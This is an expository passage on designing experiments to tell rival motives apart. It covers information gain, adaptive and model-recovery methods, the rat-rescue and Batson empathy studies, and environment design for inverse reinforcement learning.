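| Test | Helping rate under sympathy | Helping rate under approval | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner watches | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits |
| Nobody can ever learn who helped | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.28 bits |
| Someone may discover the help later | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.14 bits |

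In the secret test, seeing the helper help raises the probability of sympathy from 0.5 to 0.8, and seeing it rest lowers the probability to 0.2. Either result leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is 0.28 bits. In the third test, helping barely changes the odds because both drives make it likely, but a refusal makes approval eight times as probable as sympathy. Refusals happen on only 22.5% of trials, so the average gain is 0.14 bits.

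The scores can also be used to estimate how many trials an experiment needs. In the secret test, each act of helping multiplies the odds in favour of sympathy by 4, and each refusal divides them by 4. A sympathetic helper helps on 80% of trials, so the odds grow by a factor of 4^0.6, or about 2.3, per trial when averaged on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, five independent trials bring the odds to 64 to 1, and a sixth brings them to about 147 to 1, past the 100 to 1 mark. The third test would need about 14 trials for a sympathetic helper and nine for one that seeks approval.

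Six trials are enough in the average case, but six is not a safe sample size. The odds reach 100 to 1 after six trials only if the helper helps at least five times, and a sympathetic helper has a 66% chance of doing so. Planning 14 trials raises the chance of reaching those odds to 96%. Stopping as soon as helping outnumbers refusing by four, or the reverse, needs fewer trials on average (6.6) and picks the wrong drive in about one of every 257 experiments.

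Box and Hill found the exact gain hard to calculate, so they used an upper bound. For two hypotheses, the bound is the product of their probabilities times the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. It gives 0.60 bits for the secret test and 0.32 for the third, which are roughly double the true values but in the right order. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, thought it strange to maximise an upper bound when a lower bound would guarantee a minimum gain. They also pointed out that with several hypotheses, the rule may favour an experiment that reveals a great deal about a hypothesis the data have nearly ruled out.

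### When the strength of a drive is unknown

So far each hypothesis has come with an exact rate of helping. In practice, "the helper has a sympathy drive" covers strong and weak drives, which predict different rates. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2024), in *Knowing what to know*, give the standard treatment, which is to average a hypothesis's predictions over its parameters:

p(y|x, m) = ∫ p(y|x, θ, m) p(θ|m) dθ,

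where x is the test and θ stands for the unknown strengths.

Suppose a sympathetic helper's rate in the secret test is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.3. The average is 0.55, which is much closer to the 0.2 predicted by the approval hypothesis, so the expected gain falls from 0.28 bits to about 0.10. If the rates in the third test are still 0.95 and 0.6, that test is now the better choice for a single trial, even though its rates are closer together than the secret test's original 0.8 and 0.2.

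More trials do not fully make up for this uncertainty. A handful of trials will identify a strongly sympathetic helper. But if the helper's rate is 0.3, distinguishing it from an approval-driven helper at expected odds of 100 to 1 would take about 160 secret trials, even if the experimenter knew both rates exactly.

Ignoring the weaker possibility would be worse. An experimenter who assumes that sympathy always means a helping rate of 0.8 will count every refusal as evidence for approval, even though a weakly sympathetic helper refuses 70% of the time. After six trials with such a helper, the expected odds are 28 to 1 in favour of the wrong drive.

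### Adaptive design

An adaptive design chooses each test using the results of the previous ones. The experimenter starts with prior probabilities for the hypotheses and their parameters, calculates the expected gain of every available test, and runs the best one. The experimenter then updates all the probabilities by Bayes' rule and repeats. The probabilities for the parameters need updating too, because the parameters affect what the next test can show.

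Suppose the first trial with the helper of uncertain strength was secret. If it helped, a strong sympathy drive is now more probable, and another secret trial is worth 0.13 bits, slightly more than the 0.12 bits for the test with possible discovery. If it refused, any sympathy drive it has is probably weak, and another secret trial is worth only 0.04 bits. The experimenter should then switch to the test with possible discovery, which is still worth 0.12 bits.

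Meeter and colleagues measured how many tosses such choices save in a simulated search for the odd coin in a set. The odd coin landed heads 45% of the time and the others 50%. One program always tossed the coin that currently looked most likely to be the odd one, as Box and Hill's rule recommends here, and another picked coins at random. Both stopped when the leading answer was 99 times as likely as the next. Choosing coins by the rule reduced the average number of tosses from 2,695 to 1,518 with three coins, and from 24,206 to 6,060 with twelve. The advantage grows with the number of candidates because most random tosses go to coins that are already unlikely to be the odd one.

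Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung were the first to use this kind of adaptive design with people to discriminate between models. They wanted to know whether memory for a list of words fades according to a power, exponential or hyperbolic curve, which decades of conventional experiments had failed to settle. For each new participant, a program chose three delays between 1 and 40 seconds at which to test memory. It began with delays of 1, 7 and 12 seconds. After the first participant's results, it chose 1, 11 and 36 seconds in one experiment and 1, 9 and 35 in another.

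The experiment had four runs of five people each. Two runs favoured the power curve, with final probabilities of 0.89 and over 0.99. The other two were inconclusive, and the power curve came last in both. Choosing good delays did not overcome the differences between participants, some of whom remembered far more than others, especially after long delays. Tests of social drives are likely to face the same difficulty, because one helper may be mainly sympathetic and another mainly eager for approval.

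Adaptive designs also depend heavily on their starting assumptions. Sloman and colleagues simulated experiments in which the prior probabilities did not match the population being tested. Adaptive design still did better than the alternatives at measuring a parameter within a known model. But when the aim was to choose between models, a bad prior could favour the wrong one, and adaptive design made this worse. The same may happen with the weakly sympathetic helper, where the experimenter's mistaken rates of 0.8 and 0.2 make the secret test look highly informative, so the program keeps selecting it even though it misleads most quickly.

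### Models without a likelihood formula

The helper has only two possible responses, so its probabilities are easy to list. A richer model may have hidden states, such as a mood or a changing estimate of what others think. The probability of a sequence of choices is then a sum over every possible sequence of hidden states. Often this sum can't be calculated, even though the model is easy to run. Statisticians call such a model a simulator model. A learning agent with a candidate drive is one example.

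Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) explain in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that the expected gain is difficult to estimate even when the model has a formula for the probability of each outcome. The calculation averages over outcomes, and for each outcome it needs a second average over everything the experimenter does not know. The second average uses the outcome probabilities, so simulator models, which have no formula for them, require a different approach.

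Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2024), in *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning*, use a neural network to get round this problem. They simulate many experiments, noting which model m produced each set of data y, and train the network to assign a score T(m, y) that maximises

average of T over matched pairs − average of e^(T − 1) over shuffled pairs.

A matched pair is a dataset with the model that produced it, while a shuffled pair combines a dataset with a model drawn at random. The network does well when it gives high scores to combinations that are more common among matched pairs than among shuffled pairs. Apart from sampling error, the resulting estimate never exceeds the true expected gain, and it approaches that gain as the network improves.

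In the secret test, the ideal network gives a score of 1.47 to sympathy paired with helping and to approval paired with refusing, and 0.08 to the other two combinations. The matched pairs average 1.19, and subtracting the second term, which is 1, leaves 0.19 natural units, or 0.28 bits. Once real data arrive, each model's updated probability is its prior probability multiplied by e^(T − 1), where T is the network's score. After an act of helping, the probability of sympathy is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, which agrees with Bayes' rule.

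A second program searches for the design with the highest estimated gain. Valentin and colleagues average the probabilities from 50 networks because a single network's result depends a lot on its random starting point.

### Model recovery

Even when an experiment scores high, the planned analysis may still pick the wrong hypothesis. Model recovery tests this directly. The experimenter simulates data from each hypothesis, runs the analysis as if the source were unknown, and counts how often it identifies the source. The results form a table called a confusion matrix.

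With seven secret trials and known rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the analysis identifies either drive correctly 97% of the time. The next table shows the results for the same number of trials when a sympathetic helper's rate may be either 0.8 or 0.3 and the analysis allows for both.

| Source of the simulated data | Analysis picks sympathy | Analysis picks approval |
|---|---|---|
| Strong sympathy (rate 0.8) | 99.5% | 0.5% |
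| Weak sympathy (rate 0.3) | 35% | 65% |
| Approval (rate 0.2) | 15% | 85% |

The overall success rate of 76% hides that the analysis gets most of the weakly sympathetic helpers wrong. An experimenter who saw this table before recruiting anyone could add a different test.

Melinscak and Bach (2020), in *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments*, scored each experiment by recovery, which is how often the analysis identified the model that generated the simulated data. They studied models of how animals learn that a cue, such as a coloured shape, predicts an outcome, such as a shock. Their program searched for the settings with the highest score by adjusting how often each cue appeared and how often the outcome followed it.

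The first comparison was between two models, so guessing would identify the right one in 50% of simulations. A conventional design known as backward blocking did so in 59.6%, and the optimised design in 99.8%. The second comparison was between four models, and its conventional design was a reversal task, in which two cues swap roles halfway through. That design identified the right model in 59.7% of simulations, and the optimised design in 94.8%. In both comparisons, the program had only vague information about the models' parameters. Giving it the exact values raised the optimised designs' results only slightly, to 100% and 95.9%, so in these cases a good list of models mattered more than precise knowledge of their parameters.

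Researchers had good reasons for choosing both conventional designs. Backward blocking first presents cues A and B together and then A alone, and the two models make different predictions about the response to B afterwards. But the fitted models gave nearly identical responses to the cues shown during the two training stages. The analysis penalised complexity, so it often attributed data from the more complex model to the simpler one. The optimised designs were less tidy but brought out behaviour that the simpler models could not reproduce.

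### Where optimised designs do and do not help

Optimising the experiment helped much less when Melinscak and Bach wanted to measure a single model's learning rate. An optimised experiment produced a smaller error than a conventional one about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This rose to between 63% and 69% when the exact learning rate was built into the design. The conventional design was already accurate, so there was little left to improve.

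Noise can also leave a well-placed experiment with little power to separate hypotheses. Wiens considered two curves that differ by at most about 0.04. Even with all 20 observations at the point of greatest difference, a test with a 10% false alarm rate had a power of only 14% when the noise variance was 1. Reducing the variance to 0.01 raised the power to 73%. When noise is as high as in the first case, the experimenter needs more precise measurements or a larger sample.

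Melinscak and Bach suspect that most designs chosen by hand are far from optimal. They cite a 2018 study by Balietti and colleagues, who asked experts in economics and behavioural science to choose two settings of an economic game so that competing models would predict different behaviour. Their settings were more expensive and less informative than those an optimisation program found.

Melinscak and Bach tested their designs only in simulation, but Valentin and colleagues also tested theirs on 326 people. The task was a three-armed bandit, in which a participant repeatedly chooses among three options that pay out with unknown probabilities. The researchers compared three models of participants' choices. In the first, people tend to repeat a choice that has just paid out and otherwise try options according to how promising they seem. In the second, people usually take the option with the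 best record, but also tend either to repeat or to avoid their previous choice. In the third, people switch between hidden states of exploring and exploiting.

The program could set the payout probabilities for two blocks of 30 choices. It selected about 0, 0 and 0.6 for one block and 1, 1 and 0 for the other. These values are more extreme than researchers normally use, and they surprised Valentin and colleagues. The second block makes sense because two options always pay. A participant who alternates between them cannot be reacting to a loss, so the alternation reveals a tendency to avoid repeating a choice, which random payouts would obscure.

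In simulations, these settings gave considerably better model recovery than conventional ones. With real participants, they left less uncertainty about which model described each person. They also changed the share of participants that each model described best, as the table shows.

| Model | Optimised payouts | Conventional payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a win, otherwise try promising options | 37% | 36% |
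| Take the best option, with a habit of sticking or switching | 45% | 14% |
| Switch between exploring and exploiting | 18% | 51% |

Valentin and colleagues assigned participants to the two designs at random, so chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result (p < 0.0001). They suggest that earlier findings may need reinterpreting, but also that people may change strategy depending on whether payouts are reliable, which none of the three models allows for. Lower uncertainty therefore does not prove that the optimised design gave the right answer, since a person's true strategy is unknown and may not be among the three models.

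The same problem could arise with the helper. A test in perfect secrecy may score highest, but people in such an unusual situation might suspect a trick and behave as if observed. Valentin and colleagues suggest choosing several different kinds of high-scoring designs, or restricting the search to realistic ones. They also preferred to fix their designs in advance, partly because participants may notice that an experiment is adapting to them and change their behaviour.

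Wiens builds this caution into the score by assuming that each model's curve is only approximately right and choosing the plan that performs best in the worst case. For the two similar curves, one such plan spread the 20 observations over ten points instead of one. Its power at the lowest noise level was 54%, compared with 73% for the single-point plan when both curves are exactly right.

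## How have experimenters separated rival social motives in animals and people?

Laboratory experiments have used setups like the room with a helper and a trapped partner. Since 2011, researchers have argued over why rats free trapped cagemates, and each side has designed new environments in which the other's explanation should fail. Social psychologists had a similar argument about people in the 1980s, which focused on what helpers do when they can easily leave.

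### Rats that open the door

In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason of the University of Chicago placed a rat in an arena with its cagemate inside a narrow plastic tube. The free rat could open the tube by tipping over its door. Each pair had one session a day for 12 days. If the free rat did nothing, an experimenter eventually opened the door halfway so the trapped rat could get out.

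According to *Rats to the rescue!*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of the paper, 23 of the 30 free rats began opening the tube regularly after about a week of learning. Only five of the 40 control rats did. The control rats had an empty tube, a tube containing a toy rat, or an empty tube with another rat loose behind a perforated divider.

These controls are evidence against the idea that rats simply like opening doors, or open them by accident when company makes them more active. In another test, a second tube held chocolate chips. Rats opened the two tubes equally fast and shared the chips in about half of the trials. But rats like company, and opening the tube also gave the free rat a companion for the rest of the session.

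To remove the reward of contact, the researchers changed the arena so that the trapped rat could escape only into a separate compartment. They put 12 rats through the original 12 days of testing, dropped three that were not opening the door, and tested the other nine in the new arena for 56 days. The tube held a cagemate for about half of that time and was empty for the rest. The rats opened the door for a cagemate and stopped opening it when the tube was empty. The researchers concluded that a rat can help without expecting contact.

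### A problem with the order

All nine rats had first learned the task in an arena where opening the door gave them contact with a cagemate. The experimenters varied whether the full or the empty tube came first, but no rat started with the contact-free version. The rats could have learned to treat a trapped cagemate as a signal that contact would follow, and they might have kept responding to that signal long after the contact stopped. Byrnes's account of desires allows for this delay because unlearning takes time.

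Alan Silberberg's group at American University suspected that the Chicago researchers had mistaken the pursuit of social contact for empathy, an objection set out in the university's *Are Rats Empathetic?* In 2014 the group ran the conditions in the opposite order. At first, opening the door released the trapped rat away from the free one. The free rats did not learn to open it, and their openings became slower and rarer. They learned once the experimenters let the two rats meet after the release. When the experimenters separated the rats again, the free rats kept opening the door for 27 more sessions. Experienced rats kept touching the door even when that no longer released anyone.

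The main evidence against the contact hypothesis had been that rats kept opening the tube for weeks without gaining contact. Silberberg's group showed that rats will do the same if they first learned to open the tube to gain contact. The group also saw released rats go back into the tube voluntarily. Once the tube was no longer new and frightening, the trapped rat may have felt little distress, so the free rat would have had little to sympathise with.

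Rats find social contact rewarding. In *Social preference in rats* (2021), Hackenberg, Vanderhooft and colleagues let rats press levers to get 45 seconds with another rat, with no restraining tube. Three rats made 62% of their presses for a cagemate over an empty chamber, and 72% for a stranger over a cagemate. In a later experiment, rats pressed more when living alone than when living in pairs.

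Researchers at Villanova University gave 19 rats a choice of three chambers, one with a restrained rat, one with an unrestrained rat and one empty. Entering the restrained rat's chamber led to that rat's release, and both occupied chambers allowed a minute of contact through a divider. In the first 12 sessions, the rats chose the unrestrained rat 48% of the time, the restrained rat 30% and the empty chamber 23%.

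That is what one would expect of rats that want company. It is weaker evidence against sympathy, because a rat that finds another's suffering unpleasant also has a reason to keep away from it. An experimenter carried out the release with a pulley, so a sympathetic rat would also have had to work out that its own entry caused it.

### Wet partners and dry partners

If rats want only company, a cagemate that is not in distress should attract them as much as one that is. Sato, Tan and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Rats demonstrate helping behavior toward a soaked conspecific*. They put a cagemate in a shallow pool, and the free rat could open a round door to let it onto dry ground. Nine of ten free rats learned to do so over 12 sessions. In a second experiment, the cagemate behind the door was on dry ground, and only one of eight rats ever opened the door. Opening the door brought contact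 in both experiments, so a desire for company does not easily explain the difference.

The water itself may explain some of the rats' door-opening. In 2017 Silberberg's group confirmed that rats would rather release a wet rat than a dry one, but traced the preference to contact and to the attraction of being near a pool. Sato and colleagues had shown that their rats avoided standing in water, but rats could avoid standing in water and still like being beside it. In a later attempt to repeat the experiment with 16 Wistar rats, none opened the door.

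Sato and colleagues also reversed the roles, and found that rats that had been in the pool learned to free their cagemates faster than the first helpers had. Empathy based on their own experience could explain this. But these rats had also spent 12 sessions on the other side of the same door and had usually escaped through it, so they may have known more about how it worked.

### Habit and interest in the door

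Training can also influence which door a rat opens. Sato and colleagues trained five rats to open a door to free a wet cagemate, and five others to open one for chocolate cereal. When both doors were available, the first group went to the cagemate first in 78% of trials and the second group in 48%. Training was not the only influence. If it had been, the food-trained rats would have preferred food about as strongly as the others preferred the cagemate.

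*Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* (2020) raises the possibility that rats keep opening the box out of habit. After repeated trials with a trapped rat, free rats went on opening the box when it was empty. Rats that began without a trapped rat opened the box only moderately often once there was one inside. Rats may therefore need a trapped rat to learn to open the box, but not to keep opening it. In the 2011 experiment, rats did stop opening an empty tube, but they had about four weeks to do so.

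Animals may also be interested in the apparatus itself. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* (2019) attributes apparent rescues to the animals' interest in the restraining device.

Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, used food to train all 14 rats to open the door of a tube before they put a cagemate behind it. They then tested the rats with food in the tube, next with the tube empty, and finally with a cagemate inside. The rats opened the door fastest for food, more slowly for a cagemate, and slowest for the empty tube. Twelve of the 14 freed the cagemate on the first trial. Ten of them opened the empty tube at least once.

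Habit or curiosity can therefore produce some door-opening, but the tube's contents also mattered. The evidence is weaker than the ranking suggests. On the second day with a cagemate, the difference from the empty tube was not statistically significant. The rats were on restricted food only while the tube held food, and because the order was fixed, their experience changed along with the contents. Releasing a cagemate always led to contact with it, so the experiment could not separate sympathy from the wish for company, and Blystad and colleagues did not intend it to.

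Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues (2016), in *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species*, point out that an animal with too little training before testing may not understand what its choice does for a partner, while too much training may inflate the rate of apparent helping. They found that many studies of food-sharing choices never checked whether the animals understood the task.

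### Calming the helper

Experimenters can also keep the arena the same and change what the free rat feels. If a rat frees its cagemate because the cagemate's distress upsets it, a drug that reduces anxiety should reduce helping. In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016) tested this with midazolam, a sedative that doctors use to treat anxiety. They also tested nadolol, which blocks some of the body's stress responses but does not enter the brain. The table shows the average number of days, out of 12, on which rats opened the tube.

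| Injection | Trapped cagemate (16 rats per group) | Chocolate (8 rats per group) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | not tested |
| Salt water | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Nadolol | 4.3 | not tested |
| Midazolam, low dose | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Midazolam, high dose | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The high dose nearly abolished helping, while the low dose did not change the number of openings. Drowsiness cannot explain the drop, since rats on the high dose opened the tube for chocolate more often than rats injected with salt water. Habit is also unlikely to explain all of the helping, because a habit should survive when the rat is calm but still active.

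The midazolam result is less useful for separating sympathy from the wish for company. The drug may have made company less rewarding, and the experiment included no group that could open a door to reach an untroubled rat. The result also can't separate concern for the cagemate from a rat's wish to end its own discomfort, because midazolam could weaken both.

In a further test, the researchers made 20 rats watch a trapped cagemate for 40 minutes and measured the rise in corticosterone, a stress hormone. Over the next 12 days, the rats with the largest rise were the slowest to open the tube, and the size of the rise accounted for about half of the variation in opening times. Some distress may prompt a rat to help while a lot may hinder it, so an experimenter cannot assume that a stronger reaction will produce more helping.

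### The rat dispute in 2026

Recent experiments have again removed contact between the rats. *Why help others?* (Chen, Han and Yin, 2023) describes one by Cox and Reichel in which a free rat could pull a chain to release a wet rat into a separate dry compartment. Free rats still pulled the chain, and did so faster over time. They slowed down when the wet compartment was empty or contained a toy.

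*Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior* (2026) tested whether rats would free a trapped rat when a clear, perforated divider kept the two apart after release. Five of eight rats freed a cagemate on at least a third of the 12 days, and four of eight freed a stranger of another strain. This is evidence against the claim that rats help only to be reunited. But with only eight rats, the result for cagemates is compatible with a true rate of helping anywhere from about 25% to 90%. The rats could also see and smell each other through the divider, so the design prevented full contact but still allowed some company.

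In *Animal empathy reconsidered*, a June 2026 review, Newen, Griem and colleagues cite evidence on both sides and do not expect more studies to show that rats are either fully empathetic or not empathetic at all. They think rats have a limited variant of empathy. That may be a good way to classify rats, but it does not settle how much of their door-opening depends on company.

*Alteration of empathy-related behaviors in two strains of mice* likewise describes the motive for freeing a cagemate as "still widely debated". Some of the mutant mice freed a cagemate and then attacked or ignored it. The study recommends observing what happens after the release and separately testing whether the animal can recognise distress.

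### Batson's escape test

The 2011 rat paper concluded that rats open the tube to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". Giving the free rat an exit can separate these motives, since leaving ends only its own distress. Chen and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which some rats could retreat to a dark room. These rats took longer to free the cagemate than rats without one, which suggests that they were trying to relieve their own discomfort. However, rats like the dark, so the room may have attracted them for reasons unrelated to the cagemate.

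Daniel Batson and four colleagues at the University of Kansas published a more complete test with people in 1981. Each participant, a female student, watched on closed-circuit television as another young woman, "Elaine", appeared to receive electric shocks. Elaine was an actor on videotape. She seemed to find the shocks very unpleasant, and the experimenter asked the participant whether she would take Elaine's place for the remaining trials.

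Half of the participants knew that if they refused, they would have to watch all ten trials. The other half had to watch only two, which they had already seen, so they could leave at once. Batson also varied empathy independently of ease of escape. In the first experiment, participants read a questionnaire that made Elaine's values and interests seem either similar to their own or very different, on the assumption that people feel more empathy for someone like themselves.

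Batson expected people with little empathy to help mainly to end their own discomfort, and so to help less when they could easily leave. The hypotheses differ in their predictions for people with a lot of empathy. If empathy merely makes watching more unpleasant, these people should also help less when they can easily leave. If empathy makes them want Elaine, the person they are watching, to be better off, leaving does not achieve that, so they should help at a high rate whether or not leaving is easy.

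The second experiment replaced the questionnaire with a placebo. The experimenters told some participants that the pill would make them feel warm and sensitive, so these participants attributed any such feeling to the pill and interpreted their response to Elaine as personal distress. They told others that it would make them uneasy, and these participants interpreted their response to her as empathy. The table gives the share of participants who offered to take the shocks.

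| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment, low empathy** | 18% (2 of 11) | 64% (7 of 11) |
| **First experiment, high empathy** | 91% (10 of 11) | 82% (9 of 11) |
| **Second experiment, low empathy** | 33% (4 of 12) | 75% (9 of 12) |
| **Second experiment, high empathy** | 83% (10 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |

Across both experiments, easy escape reduced helping from 70% to 26% among people with low empathy. Among those with high empathy, helping rose from 70% to 87% when escape was easy. Neither hypothesis predicts that rise, and with 23 people in each condition it could well be chance. The evidence against self-interest is that 20 of 23 people with high empathy helped when escape was easy, compared with six of 23 with low empathy.

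The two motives that Batson contrasted do not correspond neatly to two reward functions. The sympathetic helper from the first section preferred leaving to helping only because suffering stopped affecting it once out of sight. If the thought of the stuck partner is as unpleasant as the sight, leaving gives −10.5 and helping gives −3, so the same helper opens the door. A high rate of helping when escape was easy therefore shows that leaving would not have satisfied whatever motivated these people, but they may still have got some reward from helping.

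### Cialdini's objection

Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help because helping cheers them up. Leaving the room does not relieve sadness, so this explanation predicts the same results as altruism in Batson's experiment. To test between them, Cialdini's group gave participants a placebo and told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while. If people help to feel better, those who believe their mood can't change should have no reason to help. Among participants who were told this, encouraging empathy no longer increased helping.

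Batson's group replied in 1989 with the opposite change, telling some participants that they were about to have an experience that would lift their mood whether or not they helped. High-empathy participants who expected this lift helped as often as those who didn't. This design avoids a weakness of the placebo, since people who have just heard about a mood-fixing drug may be paying attention to the drug instead of the person in need.

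In 1990, John Dovidio and colleagues encouraged participants to feel empathy for a student with a particular problem, then offered a chance to help her with that problem or with a different one. Either kind of help should relieve sadness, but empathy increased helping only with the problem that had aroused it. This result is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that people help out of a general wish to feel better.

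In 1997 Cialdini's group suggested that people help someone they empathise with because they see part of themselves in the other person. Batson's group disputed this as well. Together, the experiments make simple escape and simple mood repair poor explanations for much of the helping that goes with empathy. They do not rule out self-interested motives that depend on the particular person's problem, such as avoiding guilt about that person.

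### Changes that recur

Experimenters in both disputes relied on a few changes to the environment. Each change removes a condition that one motive depends on and, as far as possible, keeps everything else the same.

| Change | Motive that should produce less helping | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Remove contact after the release | Wish for company | Earlier training has taught the helper to expect contact |
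| Remove the audience | Wish for approval | The helper imagines an audience, or suspects a hidden one |
| Offer an easy escape | Wish to end one's own distress | Distress persists after leaving, or the exit is attractive in itself |
| Raise the cost | Whichever motive is weaker | The rival motive may simply be stronger in this helper |
| Remove the need but keep the partner | Sympathy | Something else disappears with the need, such as a pool of water |

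Removing the audience matters most for telling Sympathy Reward from Approval Reward. In Batson's first design, the experimenter knew who had refused, and participants may care more about looking kind towards someone similar to themselves. In 1986 Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues asked students to spend time with a lonely newcomer, and led some to believe that nobody would find out if they declined. Students with more empathy still offered more help in private. An approval drive that depends on actual observers would not predict this, but Byrnes's version could, because its audience can be imagined.

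Experimenters can find the limits of a motive by making it harder or more painful to act on. In 1983 Batson's group described the shocks as more painful, and even participants with high empathy now tended to leave when they could. Adding difficulty is also useful in combination with another change. Cox and Reichel's rats worked less hard to release a partner when the release brought no contact, just as the helper with two drives would work less hard in the hidden room than in the open one. The result suggests that the rats were motivated partly by company and partly by something else.

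Removing the need is difficult because an animal may respond to a distress signal without registering the trouble behind it. Such a response can be convincing, as in the ant experiments reviewed in *O Sister, Where Art Thou?* (Miler and Turza, 2021). Researchers tied an ant down with a nylon thread and partly buried it in sand. Ants from the same colony dug it out and bit the thread, although they ignored thread that held no victim. But they did not try to rescue a victim that was unconscious from cold, which was just as trapped but presumably could not release the chemical that calls for help. A simulated helper could likewise learn to silence distress signals, so an experimenter should include trials with a silent partner in trouble and trials with a false alarm.

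Batson's experiment was informative because it varied two factors in combination instead of one at a time. A similar design for rats would use four untrained groups. The partner would be either distressed or comfortable, and would escape either into the free rat's area or into a separate one. A rat that wants company should learn to open the door in both groups where the partner escapes into its area. A rat moved by its partner's distress should learn in both groups with a distressed partner, including the one where the two animals never meet.

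## How does an algorithm choose the next environment when learning a reward?

The experimenters who studied rats and students chose each new environment by hand, usually to test a rival explanation of the last result. Active reward learning, a form of adaptive design, automates this choice. A program assigns a probability to each possible reward function, and these probabilities, called its belief, determine the next question or test. Early programs chose questions about behaviour in a single environment, while some newer ones also choose the environment.

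### Questions about a single environment

Manuel Lopes and colleagues applied active learning to inverse reinforcement learning in 2009. Their program asks an expert (the agent whose reward it is trying to learn) which action it would take in a given state. The program picks states where its current belief leaves the answer most uncertain. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) notes that an answer can also be uncertain because several actions are equally good. For example, an expert in a state it can never leave has no reason to prefer any action, so its answers stay random however often the program asks.

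In a 2017 method by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues, the program generates two trajectories, or sequences of states and actions, and a person picks the better one instead of giving a demonstration. Each choice usually provides less information than a demonstration, but people can judge behaviour they could not perform well themselves.

Neither kind of question can separate rewards that imply the same preferences over everything that can happen in the environment. Suppose that the helper's approval drive gives +10 for a release instead of +4. In the original room, every course of events that starts with the partner stuck then scores exactly 10 more under approval than under sympathy. For example, opening the door at once gives 7 under approval and −3 under sympathy, and never opening it gives 0 and −10. Both drives therefore rank these courses in the same order, and the helper would answer any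 question about them the same way under either drive. A choice between starting with the partner just out and starting with it out for a while would separate the drives, but the helper never faces that choice in this room.

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) illustrates a similar problem with a maze that has three goal squares. If every demonstration starts in the same place, the expert always goes to the nearest goal and never shows that the other two are goals, so more demonstrations in that maze do not help.

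### The environment where a compromise does worst

Kleine Buening and his co-authors let the program choose the environment for each demonstration. In every round, the program draws a sample of reward functions from its current belief. For each available environment, it then finds the best compromise, which is the policy with the lowest average regret across the sample. Regret is the gap between the best return a reward function allows and the return the policy gets under that reward function. The program selects the environment where even the best compromise has a large average regret:

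max over T of min over π of E[V\*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)].

T is the environment, π is the policy, and the average runs over the sampled reward functions R. V\* is the best achievable return, and V is the policy's return. A policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so the best compromise is the optimal policy for the average of the sampled rewards.

The expert then acts in the selected environment, and the program updates its belief by Bayes' rule. This update allows for mistakes because it assumes a noisy expert that takes better actions more often, whereas Amin and Singh's greedy rule deletes every reward function that conflicts with the expert's choices.

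Suppose the belief is evenly split between the original sympathy and approval drives, and the experimenter can set the penalty for pulling the concealed lever. The sympathetic helper gains 9 minus the penalty by pulling it, while the approval-driven helper loses the whole penalty. A compromise policy must act the same way under both drives. It pulls the lever when the penalty is below 4.5, which causes regret under the approval drive, and rests when the penalty is above 4.5, which causes regret under the sympathy drive. The average regret peaks at 2.25 when the penalty is 4.5, so the program would set that penalty. It would never choose the original room with a penalty of 2, because opening the door is best under both drives and the compromise has no regret.

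In the maze experiment, the program could add and remove obstacles but could not move the goals or the lava squares, which the expert tried to avoid. It saw two demonstrations in each maze. After three mazes, it had found all three goals and all the strips of lava. A program that saw the same maze each time found only the nearest goal. A program that saw mazes with random obstacles did little better, and in a second version of the task it had not found all three goals after eight mazes.

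A larger test used a maze with continuous movement and three simulated robots, and varied the walls, the robots' bodies or gravity. Each program learned a reward function from 50 demonstrations. The researchers then trained a new policy on that function in each of ten unseen environments. The table gives the average score, where 100 matches the expert and 0 matches random behaviour.

| Task | Regret chooses the environments | Random choice of environments | One environment |
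|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Using several environments clearly helped with Hopper and HalfCheetah, but choosing them by regret did not help further. Choosing by regret gave better results in the other two tasks, although scores varied so much between runs that the advantage is uncertain. The method also takes a lot of computation because it has to find an optimal policy for many combinations of environment and reward, and the number of combinations grows with the square of the number of rounds. Five rounds with a simulated robot took between half a day and a full day on one machine.

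### When regret and information disagree

Bajgar and his co-authors choose each demonstration by its expected information gain about the whole reward function, using the average reduction in uncertainty described earlier. To estimate the gain, the program samples reward functions from its current probability distribution over them and simulates a few trajectories for each.

The two scores agree about the concealed lever. If the helper makes a single noisy choice between pulling it and resting forever, the information gain is also greatest at a penalty of 4.5. The scores disagree when a hypothesis is easy to test but has little effect on the return. Suppose the experimenter also doesn't know which of two corners the helper slightly prefers to rest in. If the helper chooses reliably, testing this can provide a full bit of information, as much as testing sympathy against approval, but a policy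 that picks the wrong corner has very little regret.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prefer regret, arguing that it is wasteful to reduce uncertainty about states that no optimal policy visits. An experimenter who only wants to know which drive the helper has can instead avoid this waste by calculating the information gain about the drives and ignoring the corners.

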